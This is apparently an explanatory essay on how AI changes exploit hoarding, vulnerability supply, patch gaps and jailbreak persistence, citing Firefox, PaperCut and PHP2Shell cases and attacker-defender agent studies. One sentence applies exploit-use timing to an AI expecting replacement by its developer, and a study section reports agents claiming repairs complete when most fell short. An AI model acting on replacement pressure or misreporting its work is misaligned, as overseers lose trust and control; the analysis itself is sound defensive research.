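The models also mostly found different flaws. Of the 70 distinct flaws behind the findings that still worked in September, only 16 appeared in more than one model's reports. This seems to contradict the Linux maintainers' experience, but flaws that survive nine months of repairs are probably harder to find, and many people search Linux's public source code with the same tools.

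Repeated AI searches may find a vulnerability that one search misses, so a single search is a poor guide to how long an exploit will stay secret. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could rediscover real vulnerabilities that an AI system had found before, given the files that contained them. The models could find most of the vulnerabilities over several runs, but never in a single run. Four runs of one model found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one run did, and splitting the runs among different models found even more.

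### Less reason to hoard

If Persistence falls, saving an exploit becomes less attractive. In the die game, an owner whose exploit has a Persistence of 0.9 should attack on a roll of 3 or more. At 0.3, the owner should attack on any roll. Lower Persistence reduces both the loss from using the exploit, $P-S$, and the value of having it, $V$, so the owner gives up less by attacking. Mozilla's point that attackers hesitate to use up an expensive exploit on a minor target is therefore weaker when the exploit would soon be worthless anyway. The same reasoning would apply to anyone whose advantage is fading, including an AI that expects its developer to replace it.

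Early use becomes more attractive only relative to waiting. The exploit's total value falls from 6.52 to 4.05, and its owner can use it about 1.2 times on average instead of 1.7. Defenders should expect attackers to use each exploit sooner and on less important targets, but to gain less from it. A period without attacks also becomes slightly more reassuring, because fewer attackers will find it worthwhile to save a working exploit. Whether the total number of attacks rises depends on how many new exploits attackers can find.

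Axelrod and Iliev predicted most of this in 2014. They expected a growing market for zero-days to increase the search for them, which would lower Persistence, lead attackers to use exploits sooner and reduce the price of exploits. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) attributes a similar change to AI. A half-day is an exploit that the software's maker does not yet know about, in a product that AI models search so heavily that buyers must assume the exploit will not last. D'Antoine, who writes for a security firm with an interest in this market, argues that half-days still have value, though buyers have to weigh the risks much earlier.

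Governments face the same problem. The argument for keeping a vulnerability secret has always depended on it staying useful until the government needs it. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that AI may reduce the number of exploits available to them. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the United States must change how it decides which vulnerabilities to keep secret.

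But AI could also raise the threshold by making attacks easier to notice. If Persistence stays at 0.8 while Stealth falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the best threshold rises from 2 to 3, because the owner is now more likely to lose the exploit by using it. Which effect is stronger depends on whether AI helps defenders more to find unused flaws or to detect attacks. The evidence so far is mostly about finding flaws.

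### Deterring the search

An attacker must first find an exploit, and may decide that the search is not worth the cost. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race. The attacker chooses an amount of search effort, $a$, and finds a vulnerability at the rate $ra$, where $r$ measures how productive the effort is. The defender finds and closes the same vulnerability at the rate $m$. (A rate of 2 per month means an average wait of half a month.) The attacker wins with probability

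$$\frac{ra}{ra+m}.$$

A winning attacker gains $v$ per month until the defender repairs the system. Repair happens at the rate $\mu$, so the access lasts $1/\mu$ months on average. Each unit of effort costs $c_A$, which the attacker pays in advance. The expected profit is therefore

$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-c_A a.$$

Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If even the first bit of effort costs more than it brings in, the attacker does best not to search at all. That first bit brings in $vr/(m\mu)$ per unit, so the defender deters the attacker when

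$$m\mu\ge\frac{vr}{c_A}.$$

Suppose $v$ is 4 and $r$ and $c_A$ are both 1, as in Majumdar and Chavan's illustrations. The defender can then end the attack only if the product of its two rates, for finding flaws and for repairing break-ins, is at least 4. If both rates are 1, the attacker searches and wins half the time. The defender can end the attack by finding flaws four times as fast, repairing break-ins four times as fast, or doubling both rates. Fast repair can thus make up for slow discovery, because an attacker who expects to lose access within days has less reason to look for a way in.

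Partial improvements in defense can make the attacker search harder. If $\mu$ is 1 and the defender raises $m$ from 0.25 to 1, the attacker's best response is to raise effort from 0.75 to 1. The defender still benefits, since the attacker's chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%. Full deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the policy with the lowest total cost leaves the attacker with a one in three chance of success. These figures are illustrative and don't come from real attacks.

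Faster searching by both attacker and defender doesn't affect whether this condition holds. If AI doubles both $m$ and $r$, both sides of the inequality double. Cheaper searching lowers $c_A$ and makes deterrence harder, but the defender can compensate by repairing faster.

### When the attacker keeps the prize

In this model, repair deters an attacker only because the gains stop when the access ends. That assumption is reasonable for someone who reads a company's email every day or rents out its computers, but wrong for a thief who copies a file and still has it after losing access.

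The model needs only a small extension, which is not in Majumdar and Chavan's paper, to cover this case. Replace the running gain $v/\mu$ with a single prize, $B$, which the attacker receives on breaking in and keeps forever. The expected profit becomes

$$B\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m}-c_A a.$$

The first bit of effort now brings in $Br/m$ per unit, so deterrence requires

$$m\ge\frac{Br}{c_A}.$$

The condition no longer depends on the repair rate. If $B$ is 4, and $r$ and $c_A$ are 1 as before, the defender must find flaws at a rate of at least 4. A defender with a rate of 1 loses the race half the time, whether repair takes a year or a minute. Fast repair may still stop the next thief, but it does not make this theft less attractive.

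Many attacks offer both kinds of gain. A thief might copy a company's designs and then go on reading its email. The condition is then

$$m\ge\frac{r}{c_A}\left(B+\frac{v}{\mu}\right).$$

Faster repair shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The defender can still deter the attacker by finding flaws sooner, by making them harder for attackers to find, or by limiting how much of value a single break-in can reach.

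A quick response does help if taking the prize requires time. Suppose the attacker needs access for $d$ months and gets nothing if the defender cuts it off earlier. The chance of finishing is $e^{-\mu d}$, so the required rate of discovery falls to

$$m\ge\frac{Br}{c_A}e^{-\mu d}.$$

With a prize of 4 and a repair rate of 4 per month, a theft that takes a month requires a discovery rate of only about 0.07. If the theft takes an hour, it requires a discovery rate of 3.98, almost the same as with no repair.

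## Is the supply of software vulnerabilities running out?

An attacker who loses an exploit needs a new flaw to replace it. In April 2026 Mozilla argued that software like its Firefox browser will eventually have no flaws left, because a program contains a finite number of defects and with AI "we can finally find them all".

The argument starts with how people used to search for vulnerabilities. One method is *fuzzing*, in which a tool automatically feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes, but it tests some parts of a program poorly. Expert researchers find what fuzzers miss by reading the code, but they are few and the work is slow. Flaws that only an expert could find therefore favoured the attacker, who could spend months on a single one while the defender had to cover the whole browser. If a machine can find everything an expert can, the defender can clear out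 these flaws cheaply.

Mozilla drew this conclusion from its work with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic. Mozilla's staff had come across no kind of flaw that humans could find and the model could not. The model had also found nothing that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that stronger models will not uncover flaws that humans cannot understand. Mozilla attributes this to the way programmers build Firefox, in modules so that people can reason about it. It concedes in a footnote that this could change. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for humans to understand, and bugs may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

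### Firefox since April

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox bugs fixed in 2025, according to Anthropic. A later model, Mythos Preview, found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that 423 security bugs from all sources were fixed in April. Some of the bugs fixed that spring had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years.

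Only scattered figures are available for the autumn. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities in Firefox at the end of September. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 fixes in a single release a month later.

| Period or release | Security fixes in Firefox |
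|---|---|
| A typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Reported on 30 September 2026 | 76 |
| Firefox 159, late October 2026 | 167 |

The rows don't measure the same thing, so they don't establish that the count peaked and then declined. The April figure covers several releases, while the October figure covers one. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, so each contains fewer weeks' worth of fixes. It also now publishes a separate notice for each memory-safety bug that its own staff find, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). In Firefox 150, by contrast, three notices covered 316 bugs. The number of notices could therefore rise steeply even if the number of bugs fell.

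The supply had clearly not run out by the autumn, though. Firefox 159 alone contained several times as many fixes as a typical month of 2025. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported another batch found by a rival model, so either the spring searches had missed these flaws or newer code had introduced them. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reported in late November that fixing vulnerabilities takes up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier.

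So far, searches of other heavily examined software have not turned up fewer vulnerabilities. Google's Chrome browser had a record 429 fixes in June, according to 何. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in all software passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The head of the internet company Cloudflare expects AI to keep uncovering critical flaws for years (TechSpot, *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO*, 2026).

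But finding many vulnerabilities doesn't prove that many remain, because the total also depends on how well people search. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a team at Arizona State University that looked for flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models and found about 300. The team found about 600 after organising the models' work better, and about 1,000 after training on the properties of known vulnerabilities. To show that the supply is shrinking, someone would have to repeat the same search with the same effort and find fewer, much as a biologist tracks a lake's fish population by the catch per hour with the same net. Neither the Firefox totals nor the Linux figures come from such a repeated search.

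### Old code and new code

Researchers looked for signs of depletion long before they used AI to find vulnerabilities. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) examined vulnerability records for several operating systems and found little or no evidence that discovery slowed as the software aged. This weakened the case that finding and fixing flaws was making software safer.

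Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful answer in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by separating old code from new. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers gave security unusual priority, for seven and a half years. About 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that time were already in the code when the study period began, and the other 38% came in with later code. Reports of the older flaws became less frequent, but slowly, since their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

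So the total can stay steady while the stock of old flaws shrinks, because new flaws keep arriving. Firefox's totals also combine the two. Fixing a 20-year-old bug reduces the old stock, whereas a bug introduced last month shows only that the supply continues.

### What a search can miss

In October 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe gave several reasons why even a superintelligent AI could not find every flaw, in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026). The first is that a program can break a rule that is not written in its code. Suppose a hospital allows only doctors with US citizenship to see certain patient records, but its software also lets in nurse practitioners who are US citizens. Nothing in the code looks wrong, so recognising the flaw requires knowing the hospital's rule, and sometimes the hospital has not yet decided what the rule is.

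This objection is much stronger for a hospital database than for a browser. Everyone agrees that a web page should not be able to take over the computer that displays it, and a program that corrupts its own memory is faulty whatever its owner wants. Many of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla described are of this kind.

Saxe also points out that when a search stops finding flaws, there may be none left, or the searcher may be using the wrong method. He recalls that Halvar Flake, another security researcher, compared the search for bugs to fishing in a murky lake, where catching nothing with a line may only mean that the fisher needs a net. This applies to browsers too. Firefox's developers had fuzzed and reviewed it for decades when AI found hundreds of new bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* compares this to the early days of fuzzing, when another new tool exposed a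 backlog of bugs.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If each finds 100 flaws and 50 of them are the same, each search seems to catch about half of all the flaws. That suggests a total of 200, with 50 still unfound. But this assumes that either search could have found any of the flaws. If there are another 300 that neither could find, the estimate will still be 200. This is a realistic worry, since most of the Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft fixed in the nine months of Kim and colleagues' study matched none of the AI models' findings.

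A mathematical proof removes the need to search for vulnerabilities, but only for the property it covers and under the conditions it assumes. Suppose programmers prove that a program cannot leak secrets as long as its input is safe, and then run it on data downloaded from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the input may no longer be safe, in which case the proof is still correct but doesn't apply. Such gaps are hard to avoid in large systems, because the parts often belong to different organisations that don't show each other their code.

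Saxe also points out that many damaging attacks don't need a bug. An AI-driven worm could persuade people to hand over passwords and card details, use these to buy computing power, and keep spreading. Schneier on Security likewise predicts that attackers will turn to users as software improves. This doesn't contradict Mozilla's claim about defects, but it means that people would still be open to these attacks even if no software vulnerabilities were left.

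Saxe still wants defenders to fix as many bugs as they can, and thinks they could make it quite expensive for attackers to find one before they do. Defenders of a layered program can benefit long before they have found every bug. According to Mozilla, an attacker usually needs two flaws to take over a computer through Firefox, one in the code that handles web pages and another in the *sandbox*, the barrier that keeps this code away from the rest of the machine. If there were 20 usable flaws of the first kind and 10 of the second, an attacker would have up to 200 pairs to choose from. Fixing half the flaws in each layer would leave at most 50 pairs, and fixing all of them in either layer would leave none. Mozilla also changed Firefox's design to block one family of sandbox escapes, and its logs record many failed attempts by the AI models to use this route.

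### Code written by AI

The number of flaws a program gains each month is roughly the amount of new code multiplied by the flaws per line that survive until release. AI affects both. If it lets a team write five times as much code of the same quality, the team must catch 80% of the flaws it would previously have missed to keep the monthly number of new flaws from rising.

In April 2026, Schneier on Security described software that AI writes on demand as generally full of vulnerabilities, because the models had learned from a lot of insecure code and their users often knew little about security. But the models were getting better, and AI that finds flaws can also help train AI that avoids them. Some of this software is also harder to attack, because outsiders rarely have a copy to study and the owner may soon delete it. It loses that protection if someone uploads the code to a shared library.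 These are one expert's expectations, not measurements, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

Developers can also search new code before they release it. Mozilla announced in May that it planned to scan each change to Firefox as it comes in. If such scans work as well as the searches of old code, most new flaws will never reach users, and the number that do could fall even while programmers write more code. Mozilla's footnote describes the risk that AI-written code becomes too complicated for this to work. Repairs are also new code, and Hendrix and Faler link the rush to patch to a series of outages in November at companies and US government agencies.

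### A queue of flaws

Two mathematical models from 2026 show how much depends on the inflow of new flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and a flaw leaves when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. Attackers succeed more often when the queue is longer.

In one example, five flaws arrive in each period, the defender can patch up to 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes arrivals, patching and attacks all four times as fast, the queue of unpatched flaws stays the same length, but attackers now exploit 8.24 flaws per period. They are no more likely than before to reach any given flaw first, but four times as many flaws arrive. If only the defender fails to speed up, exploits rise more than sixfold.

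The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI also brings in new flaws faster. If five flaws still arrived per period while the attackers and the defender both became four times as fast, the same model would give only about 0.1 exploits per period (a calculation that is not in the paper). The defender could patch ten flaws per period, so there would rarely be a queue. Equal progress on both sides can therefore be very good for the defender, provided that new code does not bring more flaws.

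But when Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects, they found that very long repair delays were much more common than a simple model of random waiting times would predict. Such delays are especially dangerous if more attackers target a flaw the longer it stays open.

### When both sides become twice as fast

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) adds this gathering of attackers to the queue model. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, perhaps by sharing the method, and leaves after exploiting it once. The number of attackers on an open flaw therefore grows at a net rate $\kappa$, the rate at which each one attracts others minus the rate at which each one leaves. The defender discovers any given flaw at rate $\delta$ and can patch discovered flaws at rate $\mu$, while new flaws arrive at rate $\gamma$. Because patching must first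 keep up with these arrivals, a discovered flaw gets through the queue at an effective rate of only $\mu-\gamma$.

The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if both defensive rates exceed the growth of attackers:

$$\delta>\kappa\quad\text{and}\quad\mu-\gamma>\kappa.$$

In the paper's main example, AI doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, and also doubles the defender's rates of discovery and patching. The inflow of flaws does not change, and neither does the rate at which attackers finish and leave. The last row of the table is not in the paper but follows from its formulas:

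| | Before | After both sides double |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth of attackers, $\kappa$ | 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Discovery, $\delta$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching, $\mu-\gamma$ | 1 − 0.8 = 0.20 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | Infinite |
| Expected exploits of a flaw that stays open for the median time | 4.3 | 0.8 |

Patching was the bottleneck before the change. It is now six times as effective, but discovery has only doubled and the growth of attackers has more than tripled, so discovery is too slow.

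In Cosandal and colleagues' example, the infinite average comes from a few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time. The chance that the defender has not found a flaw after time $t$ is $e^{-0.5t}$, while the expected number of attackers on it grows roughly like $e^{0.55t}$. The product, $e^{0.05t}$, keeps growing, so longer hidden periods add more to the average. A typical flaw suffers fewer exploits than before because the defender closes it much sooner, so the added danger comes from rare disasters.

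A real flaw cannot attract an unlimited number of attackers, and the average number of exploits is no longer infinite if attackers lose interest over time. In a second version of the model, the rate at which each attacker attracts others starts at $\lambda$ and decays at the rate $\beta$ after the first attacker finds the flaw. It follows from the paper's equations that the average number of exploits is then at most $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, however slow the defender is. This limit can still be large. It is about 2,980 when $\lambda=0.8$, its value after the doubling, and $\beta=0.1$, a value Cosandal and colleagues use elsewhere.

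Even in the first version, the defender can restore a finite average by raising discovery to slightly more than 2.2 times its original rate instead of doubling it. Cosandal and colleagues also calculate how best to divide a fixed budget between discovery and patching. If the two can total 0.7 and the inflow is 0.3, the best split is 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for patching. Keeping up with new flaws takes 0.3 of the patching, and the remaining 0.4 of the budget is divided equally between finding flaws and clearing the queue, so a lower inflow frees capacity for both.

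### Where the stock can drain

Mozilla's argument is most convincing for old code that changes little, has active maintainers and fails in ways that software can detect. An image-decoding library, for example, does the same job for years, and an image that makes it overwrite its own memory has clearly exposed a flaw. Repeated searches with different tools should eventually leave little to find, even if nobody can prove that nothing remains. Attackers will then have to work much harder for each exploit, although they can still use flaws that defenders have just fixed. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports working exploits, at about $1,000 each, built from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

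Firefox as a whole is different because Mozilla adds code in every release. Its old flaws may run out, but the total can fall only until Mozilla is adding flaws as fast as it fixes them. The number remaining could be low if Mozilla catches most new flaws before release. Companies that produce large amounts of AI-written software without such checks will probably accumulate more flaws.

Software that enforces an organisation's rules can acquire flaws even if nobody changes the code. If a hospital decides that doctors may see only their own patients' records, a program that correctly gave them wider access is now flawed. Searching the code alone cannot reveal this, so such flaws will keep appearing as long as organisations change their rules.

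Many older devices are hard to patch. An internet-connected camera whose maker has gone out of business receives no new code, so its flaws are finite in Mozilla's sense. But nobody will patch them, so attackers can use every flaw that a search uncovers until the owner unplugs the camera.

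## Does a patch protect users once it is published?

Publishing a patch can put users who have not yet installed it in more danger, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. The balance between attackers and users therefore shifts several times between the first report of a flaw and the last installation of the patch.

### From report to installation

| Step | Who becomes safer | Who is newly exposed |
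|---|---|---|
| A researcher privately reports the flaw | Nobody yet | Every user, if word gets out |
| The maker writes and tests a fix | The maker's own servers, if it updates them first | Every user, since more people now know about the flaw |
| The maker releases the fix | Users who install it at once | Users who don't, because attackers can study the fix |
| Users install it over the following weeks | Each machine that gets it | Machines still without it, as attack tools spread |

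PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) calls a private report "a head start" for the people who have to fix the flaw, and tells them to expect several days of work. But they have a head start only if no attacker already knows about the flaw. In April 2026 the maker of cPanel, a program for managing web servers, released a fix about 28 hours after confirming a report. cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* says more than 98% of servers have since updated. Yet webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that a hosting company had seen attempts to exploit the flaw 64 days before the fix, though it adds that this date doesn't fully fit other public statements. An update keeps out new intruders but does not remove one who is already inside. The head of the hosting company advised anyone who had not restricted access to cPanel during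 those 64 days to treat their servers as possibly compromised.

Before releasing a patch, makers of widely used software often tell its distributors about the flaw under an *embargo*, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date. Each extra person who knows could leak it, and AI agents can now quickly find an exploit from little more than a rumour. Schneier quotes Simon Willison's comment that this speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects use embargoes. Without a warning, however, distributors would have no update ready for their users on the day of release.

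### What a published fix gives away

A published patch protects only the users who install it. Anyone who compares the patched software with the old version can see what changed and guess where the flaw was, and that flaw remains on every machine that hasn't been updated.

Attackers learn from a patch by comparing the program before and after it. The program may have millions of lines, but the patch changes only a few, and the change usually suggests what was wrong. The attacker still has to work out how to exploit the flaw but no longer has to search for it. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that Google had discovered an AI tool designed to do this.

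Attackers can exploit a flaw very soon after its patch is published. On 17 July 2026, WordPress, a program that runs many of the world's websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site with one anonymous request. Attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, before most administrators had read the warning, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

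### An AI-run attack on print servers

PaperCut is a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. Four days later, an attacker began to build new exploits by studying the patches. The security company GreyNoise reconstructed the campaign in GreyNoise's *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF*:

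| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker downloads the security notice and the software from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | The attacker compares the two versions and develops exploits |
| 18:39 | First break-in, in Australia |
| 21:00 | The attacker has full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | AI agents start the main campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
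| 09:30 | 78 organisations |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in; the total is at least 440 PaperCut systems |

The attacker used hundreds of AI agents running a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents. The victims included 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The first break-in took less than four hours of work, so users had four days to update because the attacker started late. Anyone who had updated by 30 August was safe from this campaign, but not from whoever had exploited the flaws before the patch.

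The agents collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 systems. A stolen password can still work after a patch, so a victim that updated on 3 September also had to change its passwords and look for any accounts or hidden connections the attacker had left behind.

The attacker had not followed up on many of the break-ins, which is partly why they gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. In some cases they got further by exploiting two flaws from 2021 that the victims had still not patched. A filter run by Cloudflare blocked at least one attack. Such a filter can protect a server while its owner prepares to update it.

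### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, attackers began trying to exploit two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, before the patch was published. They made a huge number of attempts but had little confirmed success. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to the reports collected in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

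*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces the history of one of the flaws to a security audit in 2024. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix, because the options risked breaking existing programs or creating new weaknesses. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and work on a fix stalled repeatedly. In August 2026, a review by AI companies made both flaws seem much more serious.

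The PHP project planned to release the fixes on 21 October, but news of them leaked before then. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, blamed the software company Chainguard for breaking the embargo (Gooding, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, 2026). Some attackers may have known about the flaws even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). The security company OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to observe attacks, saw the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix (OffSeq, *PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026).

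The PHP Foundation announced the fixed versions in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and urged everyone to update immediately. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ described operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. Operators could reduce the risk in the meantime, but a PHP developer warned that only updating would remove it.

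Mass attacks began shortly after the release, according to Arghire (2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). The attackers may have learned from the patches, but the leak and the publicity could also explain the timing. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Experts said that most of the available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*).

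On 28 October GreyNoise confirmed two successful attacks on its deliberately vulnerable servers, both from the same address. Its sensors had recorded 209,276 attempts since the day of the patch (GreyNoise, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). The same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls after PHP2Shell exploits hit targets in four countries. In November another flaw, phpAfterShell, reopened the same path of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

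Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of confirmed break-ins doesn't answer the question, because on 21 October nobody could be sure how hard the flaws would be to exploit. WordPress users had had only 90 minutes in July. Going offline for an afternoon is also easy to reverse, unlike the theft of customer records.

### Machines that update late or never

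Suppose a million machines need a patch. Of these, 5% will never get it, and the number of others still waiting halves every week. After $t$ weeks, the share still exposed is

$$0.05+0.95\times 2^{-t}.$$

The last column shows what happens if the number still waiting halves twice a week instead:

| Time since release | Exposed, halving weekly | Exposed, halving twice a week |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 994,000 | 988,000 |
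| 4 days | 689,000 | 480,000 |
| 2 weeks | 288,000 | 109,000 |
| A year | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Installing patches faster helps a lot against an attacker who needs four days, but hardly at all against one who needs 90 minutes. Protecting users from the faster attacker requires updates that install themselves within minutes, or a filter that blocks the attack until the patch is installed.

The exploit works on the last 50,000 machines for as long as they stay online, so attackers can use one discovery for years. Webb (2026) estimated in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix* that about 884,000 machines ran versions of PHP too old to receive a fix. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since OffSeq lists repairs for three older versions that a skilled administrator could build from source code.

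Many organisations don't plan to update quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites government figures showing that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Organisations that do patch quickly can still miss a system. In March 2017 the credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw and patched its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans. That same month, the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

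Murphy and Stone argue that organisations slow to update will bear most of the added risk from AI. In the past, attackers often left them alone, because skilled attackers were few and had more vulnerable targets than they could handle. A break-in that takes $1,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $200 on average isn't worth attempting, but it becomes worthwhile if AI cuts the cost to $20. These organisations will also have less time to update, because AI helps attackers build exploits and find unpatched machines faster.

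The PaperCut campaign fits this argument. Of the 440 compromised systems, 204 were in education, which GreyNoise attributes mainly to who uses PaperCut. The attacker seems to have broken into whatever systems it could, including those of schools, libraries and charities. But it did not follow up on many of the break-ins, so there is evidently still some limit to how many victims an attacker can exploit.

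Quick updating has limits too. It could not protect cPanel's users during the 64 days before the fix, and new versions can bring new flaws. WordPress versions older than 6.8, for example, lacked the flaws that attackers exploited in July, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), although they may have others. Much of the harm also falls on people who had no say in when the organisation updated, like the 148 million whose records Equifax lost. Murphy and Stone note that companies rarely have to pay for such harm, which gives them less reason to prevent it.

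### When the attacker can read the repair

Even an installed patch protects users only if it works. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, from October 2026, tested AI agents on five pieces of software with flaws that had no public fix, so the agents could not look up the answer. In one experiment, an attacking agent and a defending agent worked on the same software over many rounds. The attacker could read the defender's patch, and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. To win a round, the defender had to stop the attacks without breaking the software.

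The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code. Both of the defender's wins were on the same piece of software.

The attackers' 115 wins may not all have been against working patches, because the attacker also won if the defender's change broke the software. The researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to tell whether a patch had first worked and then failed. They also warn that the rounds are not independent, because the same agents continued from one round to the next with the software as they had left it. A defender that misunderstands a flaw at the start may lose many rounds for that one reason. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 117 independent trials would be, and 98% is not an estimate of how often patches fail.

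The study also tested the software at 524 points in the defenders' work where the original exploit no longer succeeded. In 92 cases, about 18%, at least one other exploit worked. These cases are not independent either, and they include unfinished repairs. Still, they suggest that a maker should keep testing after the reported attack fails, because an incomplete patch may show attackers where to look while the software is still vulnerable.

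The agents were often wrong about whether they had finished. On the nonpublic software, 9 of the 12 repairs that agents reported as complete fell short of full marks. The agents did better on 209 publicly known flaws, where they mainly had to stop a known attack. Three AI systems each repaired between 120 and 178 of these.

### Attack and defence under equal conditions

The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* were more even. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had to protect its own while attacking the other's. Every team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. A match lasted 15 minutes. The percentages in the study correspond to these numbers of teams:

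| Result | Teams, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Patched a flaw and kept the service fully available | 11 (23.9%) |
| Did both and kept all intruders out | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when any patch counted as a success. On the two stricter measures, the difference was not statistically significant. This is evidence against a large, general advantage for AI attackers, but with only 46 teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The strictest measure also overstates some defenders' success, because it counts cases where the opponent failed to find a way in.

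The attackers in these contests had less information than those in the 117 rounds. They started with only the address of the opponent's machine, while the defenders had full control of their own. That probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results, though the models, time limits and scoring also differed. The contests also had no patch gap, because each defender had only one machine to protect and could install its fix immediately.

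## Is a jailbreak used up once it is found?

When a company runs an AI model on its own servers, a jailbreak is easier to use up than a software exploit in two respects. There is no patch gap, because the company can add a safeguard for all its users at once. Every use of the jailbreak also leaves a record on the company's machines, whereas a school with a hacked print server may have nobody checking it.

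The repair is harder, though. The flaw behind an exploit is often in a few lines of code, which a programmer can correct. Nobody can point to the few numbers in a model's weights that make it give in to a certain prompt. The provider (the company that runs the model) can easily block the exact wording, but Majumdar and Chavan point out that paraphrases may still work. Using a jailbreak therefore destroys it only under three conditions:

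- The provider notices it.
- The provider can block it without refusing too many harmless requests.
- The provider keeps the block working in later models.

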